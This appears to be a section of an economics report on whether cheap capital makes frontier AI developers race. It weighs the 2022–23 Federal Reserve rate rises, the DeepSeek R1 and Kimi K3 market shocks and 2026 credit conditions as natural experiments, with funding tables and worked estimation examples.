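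Very large developers can also get money in ways that ordinary companies cannot. A biotechnology firm that could not sell shares in 2001 had few other ways to raise money. Anthropic's suppliers guaranteed much of the debt that financed its chips, which would reduce the effect of a credit squeeze as long as the suppliers stayed financially strong.

The older evidence on rivalry is thinner and applies less well to AI. Chevalier could compare cities where supermarkets had heavy debts with cities where they did not, but frontier AI is close to a single world market, which leaves no separate market for comparison. The established companies that Brown and Petersen studied faced hundreds of newcomers, so they had little reason to react to one more. With only a few developers at the frontier of AI, a single well-funded newcomer changes the competition for all of them. The muted reaction of established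 companies in the 1990s is therefore weak evidence that Google would ignore a better-funded OpenAI.

Hill and Stein's method is more useful here than their estimates. Applying it to AI would require each project's start date, a quality score that does not depend on popularity, and projects that differ in how fiercely developers compete over them. Developers rarely publish start dates. Capability scores exist, but they could rise while a model's safety got worse. Variation in competition is the easiest to find, because the same company often sells both a flagship language model and less contested products, such as speech or image tools. If cheap capital makes developers race, testing of the flagship should shrink relative to testing of the other products when money becomes easier to raise. A change in expectations about language models would produce the same pattern, so this comparison would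 still need funding changes that originate outside AI.

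## The interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023

The largest recent change in financing that began outside AI came from the Federal Reserve's effort to lower inflation. In March 2022 the American central bank's policy rate, which guides what banks charge each other for overnight loans, was close to zero. The Federal Reserve (2023) made the last of its rises in July 2023, to between 5.25 and 5.5 percent, because inflation "remains elevated". That was the highest rate in 22 years, according to NGWA's *Federal Reserve resumes interest rate hikes* (2023), and inflation had peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022.

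The rises look like a good instrument because they made capital more expensive for almost everyone, and the Fed would probably have raised rates just as far if nobody had been building AI.

Comparing AI development before and after the rises would be misleading, partly because investors expected them. Worldwide venture funding peaked in the last quarter of 2021, before the first rise, and had fallen 58 percent by the third quarter of 2022, according to CB Insights figures quoted by freewritings.law (2022). Part of that fall may have been a correction after the pandemic boom, which could have happened at any interest rate. Inflation and a slowing economy also affected AI developers' customers directly.

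### Surprises measured in minutes

Economists try to avoid these problems by using only the part of a rate change that nobody expected. Traders buy and sell futures, contracts whose price depends on interest rates in the coming months. Just before a Fed announcement, the price reflects what traders expect. If the Fed does what they expected, the price hardly moves, so a jump measures the surprise. The San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy Surprises* tracks these jumps over the 30 minutes around each announcement. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that economists treat the surprise as unrelated to other influences because little else is likely to move interest rates in so short a time.

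A large rise can contain almost no surprise. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* record that markets strongly anticipated the quarter-point rise of July 2023. The surprise can also come after the decision. *Financial Market Effects of FOMC Communication* (Acosta, Ajello and colleagues, 2025) finds that the press conferences after meetings have become the most important source of policy news, so a measurement window that covers only the written statement misses much of that news.

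A surprise may also reveal what the Fed knows about the economy. If traders conclude that the Fed is raising rates because the economy is stronger than they thought, companies may invest more. Jarociński and Karadi separate the two effects by looking at share prices, which tend to fall when borrowing just becomes more expensive and rise when the news is about a stronger economy. Another flaw is that public data from before the announcement partly predict the surprises, as Bauer and Swanson (2022) found in *A Reassessment of Monetary Policy Surprises and High-Frequency Identification*. When they removed the predictable part, the estimated effects on the economy became much larger.

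To apply the method to AI, a researcher would add up the surprises in each quarter, estimate how they changed developers' funding, and then see whether release dates, training compute or testing windows changed over the following years. The trouble is that the surprises are tiny. *Green Shields* (2025), a paper on sustainable investing, reports a standard deviation of 2.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for surprises about the current rate and 6.4 for surprises about its future path. The Fed held sixteen scheduled meetings in 2022 and 2023. If the surprises are independent, the standard deviation of their sum is

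6.4 × √16 ≈ 26 basis points

A surprise of about 0.25 percentage points is a twentieth of the 5.25-point rise. Ma and Zimmermann estimate that a one-point surprise cuts venture investment by about 25 percent, so this one would cut it by about 6 percent. If developers' training compute also fell by 6 percent, that would set them back about two weeks at the usual fivefold annual growth. Acosta and colleagues find that large surprises have become more common again, but even surprises twice this size would set developers back only about a month.

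Sixteen meetings are also too few for coincidences to average out. Over many decades, interest rate surprises would come before good and bad news about AI equally often, but in two years, one piece of news as big as ChatGPT can outweigh everything else in the data.

### Funding and spending as rates rose

American start-ups raised $348 billion in 2021 and less than half that in 2023, according to data from the research firm PitchBook in Reuters' *US startup funding drops 30% in 2023 despite AI frenzy* (2024). The table also shows private investment in AI from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), capital spending from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024) and layoffs from NerdWallet.

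| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funding, United States | $242 billion | $171 billion | −30% |
| Private investment in AI, worldwide | $103 billion | $96 billion | −7% |
| – generative AI | about $3 billion | $25 billion | almost ninefold |
| – all other AI | about $100 billion | $71 billion | about −30% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google and Microsoft | $127 billion | $127 billion | flat |
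| Technology layoffs | 164,969 | 262,682 | +59% |

AI investment fell only slightly because a large rise in funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, offset most of a large fall in the rest of AI. The rest of AI lost about as large a share of its funding as American start-ups in general, so being an AI company did not by itself protect a start-up from the slump.

Other counts differ on whether AI funding fell in 2023. Tech Brew's *AI is still a ray of hope in a dismal startup market* (2024) reports Crunchbase data showing that AI funding rose 9 percent while all venture funding fell 38 percent, from $462 billion to $285 billion. Crunchbase's AI category includes companies that do not focus only on AI (Tech Brew, 2023). The estimates also change over time. Stanford's first figure for 2022 was $91.9 billion, according to Computing's *AI investment falls for first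 time in a decade*, but Stanford HAI's 2026 edition puts it at $113 billion. The newer series still shows a fall of about 8 percent in 2023.

Growth in the cloud companies' capital spending had slowed before ChatGPT was released. By the third quarter of 2022, Alphabet's year-over-year growth had fallen from 26 percent the year before to 7 percent, and Amazon's from 42 to 7 percent, according to Futuriom's *Cloud Hyperscalers Cut Capex* (2022). Platformonomics finds that in 2023 Microsoft spent 45 percent more than in 2022, Google 2 percent more and Amazon 20 percent less.

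S&P Global (2023) reported that Amazon's finance chief had expected lower spending on warehouses and delivery, partly offset by higher spending on cloud computing, including generative AI. Yet Platformonomics estimates that Amazon's spending on cloud infrastructure fell by 10 percent, its first decline. Amazon may still have bought more AI chips by cutting back on ordinary servers, but the company's total does not show a rush to build.

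Layoffs are weak evidence that technology companies were short of money. In *Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, and other tech giants are cutting back on headcount*, Rapp and Heimer (2024) describe many of the 2023 cuts as minor corrections after a decade of hiring. In *Mark Zuckerberg calls this the ‘Year of Efficiency’*, Bove (2023) reports that Meta's chief executive declared a "year of efficiency" but planned to do more in AI. In January 2023 Microsoft announced about 10,000 job cuts and an investment in OpenAI that Bove puts at $10 billion.

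### ChatGPT in the middle of the experiment

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The policy rate was then between 3.75 and 4 percent, on the figures in the Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations*, so more than two thirds of the rise had already happened. Within two months, ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users, according to Dowd (2023), in *It’s been a tough year to raise VC*. Its success raised capability expectations among investors and gave Google and Meta a new reason to hurry, whatever money cost. (FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in Anthropic, also collapsed that November.)

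Sales of AI chips show how much ChatGPT distorts the experiment. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, when interest rates peaked. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, although the Fed began cutting rates in September 2024. Growth was probably faster in 2023 because ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge of orders from a low starting point, just as Nvidia had a much better chip to sell, the H100. Without accounting for this, the figures would suggest that high interest rates speed AI up.

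The surge could easily have hidden an effect of interest rates. Suppose that chips lose 25 percent of their value a year and that the interest rate on the money to buy them rises by the full 5.25 points, from 5 to 10.25 percent. In the simple contest model, developers would then want about 15 percent less compute. At sixfold annual growth, the industry would make up that difference in about a month.

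Even without ChatGPT, the largest buyers might not have responded much, because they hardly needed to borrow. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital projects in a year, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to S&P Global (2026). Higher rates raise the return that a company gives up when it spends its cash, but they don't force it to stop building. Some of that cash also went to OpenAI, through Microsoft's $10 billion investment. That was up to a quarter of the more than $40 billion that AI start-ups raised worldwide in the first half of 2023, according to PitchBook figures in Inquirer Business' *Venture capital funding plunges globally in first half despite AI frenzy* (2023).

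Chips were also scarce. Microsoft listed the availability of GPUs, the chips used for AI, as a risk in its annual report, and Platformonomics says Microsoft spent billions renting more GPUs from CoreWeave and other companies. When buyers are queuing, the next in line takes the place of any buyer that drops out because loans have become too expensive, so total sales may not show the fall in demand.

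The models released in early 2023 came too soon to show an effect of the rises. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months, so a version of it existed by around September 2022. OpenAI must have found the money and computers for it earlier, before most of the rises. A lack of money in 2022 would have affected later models, but developers were building those after ChatGPT had changed their plans. Researchers also have little data from before the rises to compare those models with. Segreto's count of frontier releases, for example, starts in March 2023, when the policy rate was already above 4.5 percent.

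### Comparing AI with other start-ups

A difference-in-differences design might help by comparing AI companies with other start-ups, which faced the same interest rates. A rate rise should hurt AI companies more than most start-ups because they often need a lot of money before they make a profit.

PitchBook's worldwide figures allow the comparison before and after ChatGPT. The earlier ones come from Tech Brew's *The VC slowdown is happening faster for AI startups* (2022) and the later ones from Fortune (2023). Subtracting AI from total venture funding gives the figures for other start-ups:

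| Change in funding over a year | AI start-ups | Other start-ups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the second quarter of 2022 | −44% | −21% | −23 points |
| To the third quarter of 2023 | +27% | −40% | +67 points |

The 2022 comparison suggests that high interest rates hurt AI more than other industries, but the same method applied a year later, when rates were much higher, implies that they help AI enormously.

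The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike if interest rates had not risen (parallel trends). ChatGPT breaks that assumption because it made AI start-ups much more attractive and did far less for the rest. According to Dowd's figures from Carta, which manages start-ups' share records, AI companies' Series A funding (usually a start-up's first large round) rose 58 percent between the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, while other companies' fell 54 percent. Interest rates changed far too little in those months to explain the difference.

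The comparison from before ChatGPT is cleaner, but the two groups were probably not on parallel trends then either. Brendan Burke, an analyst at PitchBook, told Tech Brew that some of the largest AI companies had missed their revenue targets, and that the boom of 2021 had favoured long-term bets such as self-driving cars. AI funding might therefore have fallen further than the rest even if rates had not risen. Sifted's *AI investment is down by 36%* (2022) gives a different count, in which AI funding fell less that year than venture capital as a whole (36 percent against 53 percent).

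The other start-ups also make a poor comparison group if investors moved money from them into AI. Each dollar moved lowers funding for one group and raises it for the other, so it counts twice in the comparison.

### Three explanations for the same record

AI developers sped up while capital became more expensive. The cost of capital may not affect racing, or excitement about ChatGPT may have outweighed its effect. Investors may also have moved capital from other technology into AI, so that the leading developers never faced a shortage. In that case, the rate rises did not test the hypothesis on those developers.

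The equations from the worked example show why the record fits all three. Suppose that ChatGPT raised expectations by 3 units and that the rate rises cut financing by 2 units for any developer they affected. As before, each unit of expectations adds one unit to racing and one to financing:

| Explanation | Effect of money on racing, b | Change in financing | Change in racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money does not matter | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3.0 |
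| Money matters, but ChatGPT outweighed it | 0.2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3.2 |
| Capital moved into AI | 0.2 | 3 | 3.6 |

Racing increases a lot in every row. Nobody knows how much ChatGPT alone added, so a researcher could not tell a rise of 3.0 from one of 3.6.

There is decent evidence that the best-known AI companies never ran short of money. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic took 10 percent of all the money American start-ups raised in 2023, which comes to about $17 billion. Jeff Laretto, a lawyer who advises technology companies, told Dowd that some new AI companies could "raise money like it's early 2021". The French developer Mistral raised more than $100 million four weeks after its founding.

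The evidence that this money came out of other technology is more mixed. Investment in generative AI rose by about $22 billion in 2023, while investment in the rest of AI fell by about $30 billion, so investors could have moved money from other AI to generative AI. But in Crunchbase's figures, worldwide venture funding fell by $177 billion and AI funding rose by only 9 percent, so most of the lost funding did not go to AI start-ups, although AI's share of the total grew.

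The number of newly funded AI companies also rose by 41 percent in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. In the simple contest model, only a bigger prize raises compute, spending and the number of competitors together, so the increase supports the view that expectations drove the boom. But most of the new companies were not frontier developers, and the boom might have been even larger if money had been cheaper.

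Developers' internal records could separate the explanations. Rates rose by 3.75 points between March and November 2022, before ChatGPT came out. If scarcer money slows developers, one that had to raise funds in those months should have cut its hiring or planned training runs more than one that had just closed a large round. Researchers would also need records of how much each developer asked investors for, how much it got and on what terms. A developer that got all it wanted on good terms never faced scarcity. If a developer got less than it wanted and still kept to its schedule, that would be evidence that scarcer money has little effect.

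Researchers could also study companies that shared the excitement about AI but not the funding. In 2023, private AI investment rose 22 percent in the United States but fell 14 percent in the European Union and Britain and 44 percent in China, according to Stanford HAI. Developers in all these places had seen ChatGPT. If their expectations rose by similar amounts, slower progress in Europe would suggest that funding affects how fast developers move. China is harder to interpret because the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips there in October 2022, so a Chinese developer might have slowed down even with ample funding.

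## The DeepSeek shock of January 2025 and the Kimi K3 release of July 2026

Twice in eighteen months, technology shares fell sharply just after a Chinese developer released a new AI model. These sell-offs look more useful than the interest rate rises because they were sudden and hit AI companies in particular. But the news behind them was about AI itself, so it could also change developers' behaviour directly, rather than through their access to money.

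### A cheap model and a late reaction

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer affiliated with a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. It is also open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, and DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

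DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released in late December. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, which saves computation. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. This training raised an early version's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025).

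DeepSeek's claim that training V3 had cost only $5.6 million worried investors. Stanford's estimates for earlier models were $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek's figure excluded earlier research and experiments. If the final training run took the same share of research compute as Denain and Wu estimate for other developers (9.6 to 22.6 percent), the total would be about $25 million to $58 million. Outsiders also disagreed about whether DeepSeek's figure was accurate. Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, said he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while others found the stated cost plausible.

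DeepSeek had published that figure on 27 December, a month before the crash. Taboga finds that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and data on R1's popularity had circulated. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. AI developers could have read the figure weeks before investors reacted to it.

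### Two sell-offs with different losers

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This time the market reacted at once. Taboga compares prices at the close on the first and last day of each window, which covers one day of trading in January 2025 and two in July 2026:

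| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |

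Taboga interprets the first sell-off as a reaction to news about the cost of making AI. If developers could train a frontier model for a few million dollars, they might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed, so Nvidia suffered most. Meta, which buys chips, gained slightly.

K3 came with no comparable claim about cheap training, and it was not especially cheap to use. Moonshot charged about half as much per token (roughly, a fragment of a word) as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used many tokens to reach an answer. Running all of Artificial Analysis's tests cost 29 percent less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost four times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5. Taboga therefore interprets the second sell-off as a reaction to the news that another company could supply frontier models. Shares fell most at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that sell similar models and have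 few other businesses. Zhipu had previously offered the highest-scoring open-weight model. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have large businesses elsewhere, hardly moved.

The market's reaction to K3 is harder to interpret than its reaction to R1. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that investors again feared that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for chips, and that chip shares fell about 10 percent over the whole week. If that figure refers to the same index Taboga uses, chip shares had already lost about 4.5 percent before K3 came out. 李's *月之暗面引爆AI交易变局，盘点新格局下的赢家与输家* reports that Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, rejected the idea that shares of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft fell because customers would switch to open models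 like K3.

Taboga does not treat either set of returns as a causal estimate. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows, and during the second, chip shares also fell more widely and the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Other news may have made the falls in share prices larger or smaller, so they are not an upper limit on the effect of the models.

### Did the first shock make money scarcer?

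The DeepSeek shock can serve as an instrument only if it changed AI developers' financing. A fall in Nvidia's share price does not directly change that financing, because Nvidia sells chips to the developers. The shares of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which pay for much of the computing, fell by only about 1 percent on average.

Meta, Alphabet and Amazon all planned to increase their capital spending in 2025. On 24 January, Meta had announced spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for the year, and it kept to that plan after the crash. In early February, Alphabet announced about $75 billion, up from about $53 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion, up from $83 billion.

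Developers that relied on outside investors could also still raise money. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in early March at a valuation of $61.5 billion. At the end of that month, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion that valued it at $300 billion, almost twice its valuation the previous October. According to InternetUA's summary, technology shares began to recover after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced large new investments in AI.

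Both companies might have raised even more if DeepSeek had never released R1. But a serious shortage of money should have shown up as smaller rounds, lower valuations or delayed deals, and these rounds show no sign of one.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled over the following year, from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion. Taboga attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of something rises when it gets cheaper. Weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 was released to 7.5 trillion a year later. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI kept almost the same share of that usage, 62 percent compared with 64 percent a year earlier.

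These figures show that the fears about chip demand were wrong, or at least premature, but not how R1 affected that demand, since Nvidia might have sold more or less without R1. Some of the sales in the first quarter after the crash probably came from orders customers had placed earlier.

#### Financing after K3

K3's effect is harder to judge. Futures contracts linked to the shares of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet public, fell 1.8 and 5.0 percent respectively in Taboga's window. But *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, as saying that valuation estimates for the two companies had fallen by $314 billion. Even if both had fallen 5 percent, they would have had to be worth about $6.3 trillion together to lose that much. The two figures may cover different periods or markets, and Taboga warns that the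 futures, which trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, may be a poor guide to value. Neither figure measures how much money the companies could raise. Anthropic's record share sale four months later suggests that K3 did not stop it from raising money.

K3 more clearly changed financing for Chinese developers. After its share price fell 35.1 percent, Zhipu would have to sell 54 percent more shares to raise the same amount. Moonshot's position improved. Taboga cites reports that the company was seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue.

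Zhipu's shares fell because a rival had overtaken its best model, so if Zhipu then hurried out a replacement, it could be responding to K3 rather than to its share price. That weakens the comparison, which otherwise looks promising because money became scarcer for one developer and more plentiful for another.

### Other reasons to hurry

Both releases fail the exclusion restriction because developers also learned from them about a new rival. ifeng's *中国开源大模型Kimi K3，干崩了美股半导体* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Ion Stoica as saying that Moonshot had narrowed the gap between Chinese open models and the best in the world from between six and nine months to two or three. An extra month of testing would use up a sixth of a six-month lead but half of a two-month lead.

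R1 also showed other developers cheaper ways to build reasoning models. On 25 January, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described a small-scale version of DeepSeek's approach. They trained a much smaller model on only 8,000 mathematics problems, which raised its score on the contest from 16.7 to 33.3 percent. Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, set out to reproduce R1 in full. Developers that learned to do more with the same chips could release better models sooner, even if they had less money.

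In the contest model, cheaper methods act like a fall in c, the cost of compute, because each dollar buys more capability. Cheaper capital works the same way. A researcher who sees developers speed up after R1 could therefore mistake the effect of better methods for that of easier money, or miss the effect of scarcer money because better methods outweighed it.

Both releases also made AI development look more like a contest between nations. Mercer and colleagues report speculation that DeepSeek timed R1 to coincide with President Trump's inauguration, or to overshadow Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. K3 cast doubt on the belief that American limits on chip exports would hold China back. A developer that expects its government to favour national champions, or to blame them for falling behind, has a reason to move faster whatever its investors think.

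Some invented numbers show how these influences could distort an estimate. As in the earlier worked example, suppose that each unit of financing adds 0.2 units to racing. A rival's release lowers a developer's financing by 0.1 units, but the news of the rival itself adds 0.5 units to racing:

Change in racing = 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.5 = 0.48

Estimated effect of financing = 0.48 / (−0.1) = −4.8

The true effect is 0.2, but the estimate has the wrong sign and is 24 times as large, which would imply that scarce money makes developers race much harder. The error is so large because the calculation divides the effect of the rival by the change in financing, and the shock hardly changed financing.

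### What developers did next

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, four days after the crash. Mercer and colleagues describe it as a response to DeepSeek. But when OpenAI previewed o3-mini on 20 December, it said it planned to launch the model around the end of January. DeepSeek therefore cannot be the reason OpenAI built o3-mini, and it probably had little effect on the release date, though it may have affected the terms on which OpenAI offered the model.

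Prices are better evidence of a response. Mercer and colleagues, writing in early February, report that OpenAI had cut its prices twice in recent days. They also mention speculation that DeepSeek would force OpenAI to rush its next release. OpenAI announced Deep Research, a tool that searches for and summarises information, on 2 February, but they considered it too early to tell whether OpenAI had rushed the tool. The complaints about short testing in April 2025 named American rivals.

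American companies also began to compete more directly with open models. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS open-weight models in August 2025. Taboga compares this to how software companies in the 1990s embraced free software and sold services around it. A shortage of cash is an unlikely reason to give a model away, so the release probably had more to do with rivals than with financing.

The best-known response to K3 was Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released eight days later, on 24 July 2026. Anthropic described it as close to Fable 5 at half the price (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Google also released new models, including the fast and efficient Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Alibaba previewed its flagship Qwen3.8 Max within days of K3.

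These dates look less remarkable given how often developers release models. Anthropic released four models in two months, the fourth being Opus 5, or about one every 15 days (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*). At that rate, there is about an even chance of an Anthropic release in the eight days after a randomly chosen date. By Segreto's count, the leading developers together released a flagship model every eight days in 2026, so one of them would probably have released something soon after K3 anyway.

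The price of Opus 5 does not clearly show a response to K3 either. Anthropic charged the same as for Opus 4.8, released in May. Caixin's *Anthropic发新模型Opus 5 性能接近Fable 5价格砍半* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released several versions since Opus 4.5 in November without raising the price. Opus 5 gave customers much more for their money, but Anthropic had already been offering better models at the same price for months.

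#### Models held in reserve

Some commentators think American developers keep trained models in reserve and release them when a rival catches up. Taboga says that the releases after K3 fit this idea but that no public evidence confirms it. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested Opus 5 in the eight days after K3 came out, so it must have done most of the work earlier. But the same would be true of any developer that had a new model almost ready and had never planned to hold it back.

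If developers do keep models in reserve, their release dates are a poor measure of how fast they are building. A rival's release could shorten the gap between two models without speeding up research, and the developer might look slower later, once it had used up its reserve. To find out whether K3 made Anthropic race, researchers would need to know when Anthropic finished training Opus 5, when it first planned to release it, whether it changed that plan after 16 July, and whether evaluators had to stop early. Cutting short a planned test to release the model sooner would be evidence of racing, but if Anthropic released a finished model on schedule, K3 had no effect on its timing.

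### How the event date changes the result

R1 has at least three possible event dates: 27 December, when DeepSeek published its cost claim; 20 January, when it released R1; and 27 January, when the market fell sharply. OpenAI released o3-mini 35 days after the first date and four days after the last. Developers follow technical papers closely and could have responded long before investors did, so 27 January may be the wrong date for studying developers' behaviour.

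The Bluesky study sensibly uses 27 January, because it measures when the general public noticed DeepSeek. *AI Premium* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) lists both January dates in its calendar of model releases but uses 20 January for its study of share prices.

They first estimate each company's exposure to AI from how closely its share price follows growth in AI use on OpenRouter. They then compare the most and least exposed companies around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 0.70 percentage points from the release day to the next trading day, and by 1.73 points over the period ending five trading days after release. Adjusting for common influences on share prices reduces these figures to 0.45 and 0.93.

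American markets were closed for a holiday on 20 January 2025, so the study counts 21 January as the release day for R1. The crash then falls on the fourth trading day after release:

| Event date | Release day and next trading day | Through five trading days later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 21–22 January, before the crash | 21–28 January, includes the crash |
| 27 January | 27–28 January, includes the crash | 27 January–3 February, includes the crash |

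With the 20 January date, the shorter window excludes the DeepSeek crash. Suppose, for illustration, that the most exposed companies did 10 percentage points worse than the least exposed on 27 and 28 January, and that the two groups did equally well on 21 and 22 January. Changing the date for this one release would then lower the average over all 29 releases by 10/29, or 0.34 points, and cut the short-window result from 0.70 to 0.36. The real effect could be smaller or have the opposite sign, because the measure of exposure does not simply pick out chipmakers. AMD, which makes AI chips, is among the companies with the most negative exposure.

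A longer window includes the crash whichever of the two dates it starts on, but it also includes more unrelated news. The window beginning on 27 January includes the release of o3-mini and ends on the first trading day after OpenAI announced Deep Research. The window beginning on 21 January includes a new model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Moonshot had also released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1.

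Borri and colleagues also find that shares in the most exposed companies tend to outperform before a leading developer releases a model. Investors may have heard about the model early, or developers may release models when interest in AI is already rising. In either case, a window that starts with the release will miss some of the reaction. The best safeguard is to choose the date without relying on share prices, and to report the results for other plausible dates too.

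### What the two events can identify

Comparing the two releases might seem to cancel out the effect of a new rival, since both introduced one. Let k be the effect of a new rival on racing, m the effect of cheaper methods, and b the effect of a unit of financing. F₁ and F₂ are the changes in financing after R1 and K3:

Change in racing after R1 = k + m + bF₁

Change in racing after K3 = k + bF₂

Difference = m + b(F₁ − F₂)

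Comparing the two releases removes the effect of a rival only if that effect was equally strong both times, which is unlikely because the competition had changed a great deal in eighteen months. Even if it was, the comparison cannot separate the effect of cheaper methods from the effect of financing, however precisely researchers measure developers' behaviour.

The two releases are more useful for studying how developers respond to rivals. Financing for the leading American developers seems to have changed little after R1, so the price cuts that followed are reasonable evidence of a response to competition or to cheaper methods. A larger study could take every release that took the lead on Epoch AI's capability index and compare developers' prices, release plans and testing in the weeks afterward with those in ordinary weeks. That would show how much developers hurry when a rival pulls ahead,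 but not how much cheap capital adds to that.

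## The tightening of credit for AI in 2026

Neither Chinese release seems to have greatly reduced the leading American developers' funding. But borrowing became harder for many AI companies in the second half of 2026, and by then they relied on it far more than when the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022.

### From profits to debt

*Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin published in January (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), described how the building plans of the largest builders, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, had outgrown their profits. These companies had long carried much less debt than other American companies because their profits covered their investment. Issuing new shares was unattractive because AI valuations were volatile and each sale dilutes existing owners, so the companies borrowed.

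A growing share of AI loans came from private credit, in which specialised funds negotiate directly with a borrower and usually hold the loan until it is repaid. These funds' outstanding loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of their lending. At the start of the year, they charged AI companies an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, only slightly more than the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers.

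Aldasoro and colleagues see a conflict between these ordinary interest rates and AI companies' very high share prices. They suspect that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. But both prices could be right, because a lender gets back only the loan and the interest, however well the company does. A company with a good chance of enormous profits and a moderate chance of failure can therefore deserve both a high share price and an ordinary interest rate. The paper's category of AI companies also includes big-data and cloud companies, so the average may not apply to frontier developers.

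### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic, published in August, shows how easily a frontier developer could borrow in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced its $50 billion building plan, yet lenders supplied nearly all the money, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

A separate company, set up for the purpose, borrows the money for the chips, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. If selling the chips does not raise enough, Broadcom makes up the difference for most of the lenders:

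| Portion of the chip debt | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom's guarantee was worth at most 2.75 points to lenders, the gap between A2 and B, because part of that gap pays B's investors for being repaid last. On $24 billion, the full gap comes to $660 million a year, or about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. Anthropic could have afforded that, but it is unclear whether investors would have lent $24 billion without the guarantee, since they bought only $4.5 billion of the unguaranteed debt.

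Borrowing for the data centres cost more than borrowing for most of the chips. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, project companies of the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent, even though Google backed the rent. Epoch AI suggests that lenders were worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Nine weeks later, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among AI's lenders. Most of the deals in the case study date from before the lenders' mood changed, so they are good evidence about the first half of 2026 but weaker evidence about the period after it.

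### The first signs, in July

The largest companies' borrowing costs had risen slightly by July. Murugaboopathy (2026), a Reuters analysis, gives median figures for bonds sold by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The credit spread is the extra yield a borrower pays over government bonds, here in basis points:

| | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|
| Spread on 2- to 4-year bonds | 30 | 40 |
| Spread on 5- to 7-year bonds | 50 | 60 |
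| Spread on bonds of more than 20 years | 108.5 | 118 |
| Extra yield offered to sell a new bond | 2.25 | 12 |

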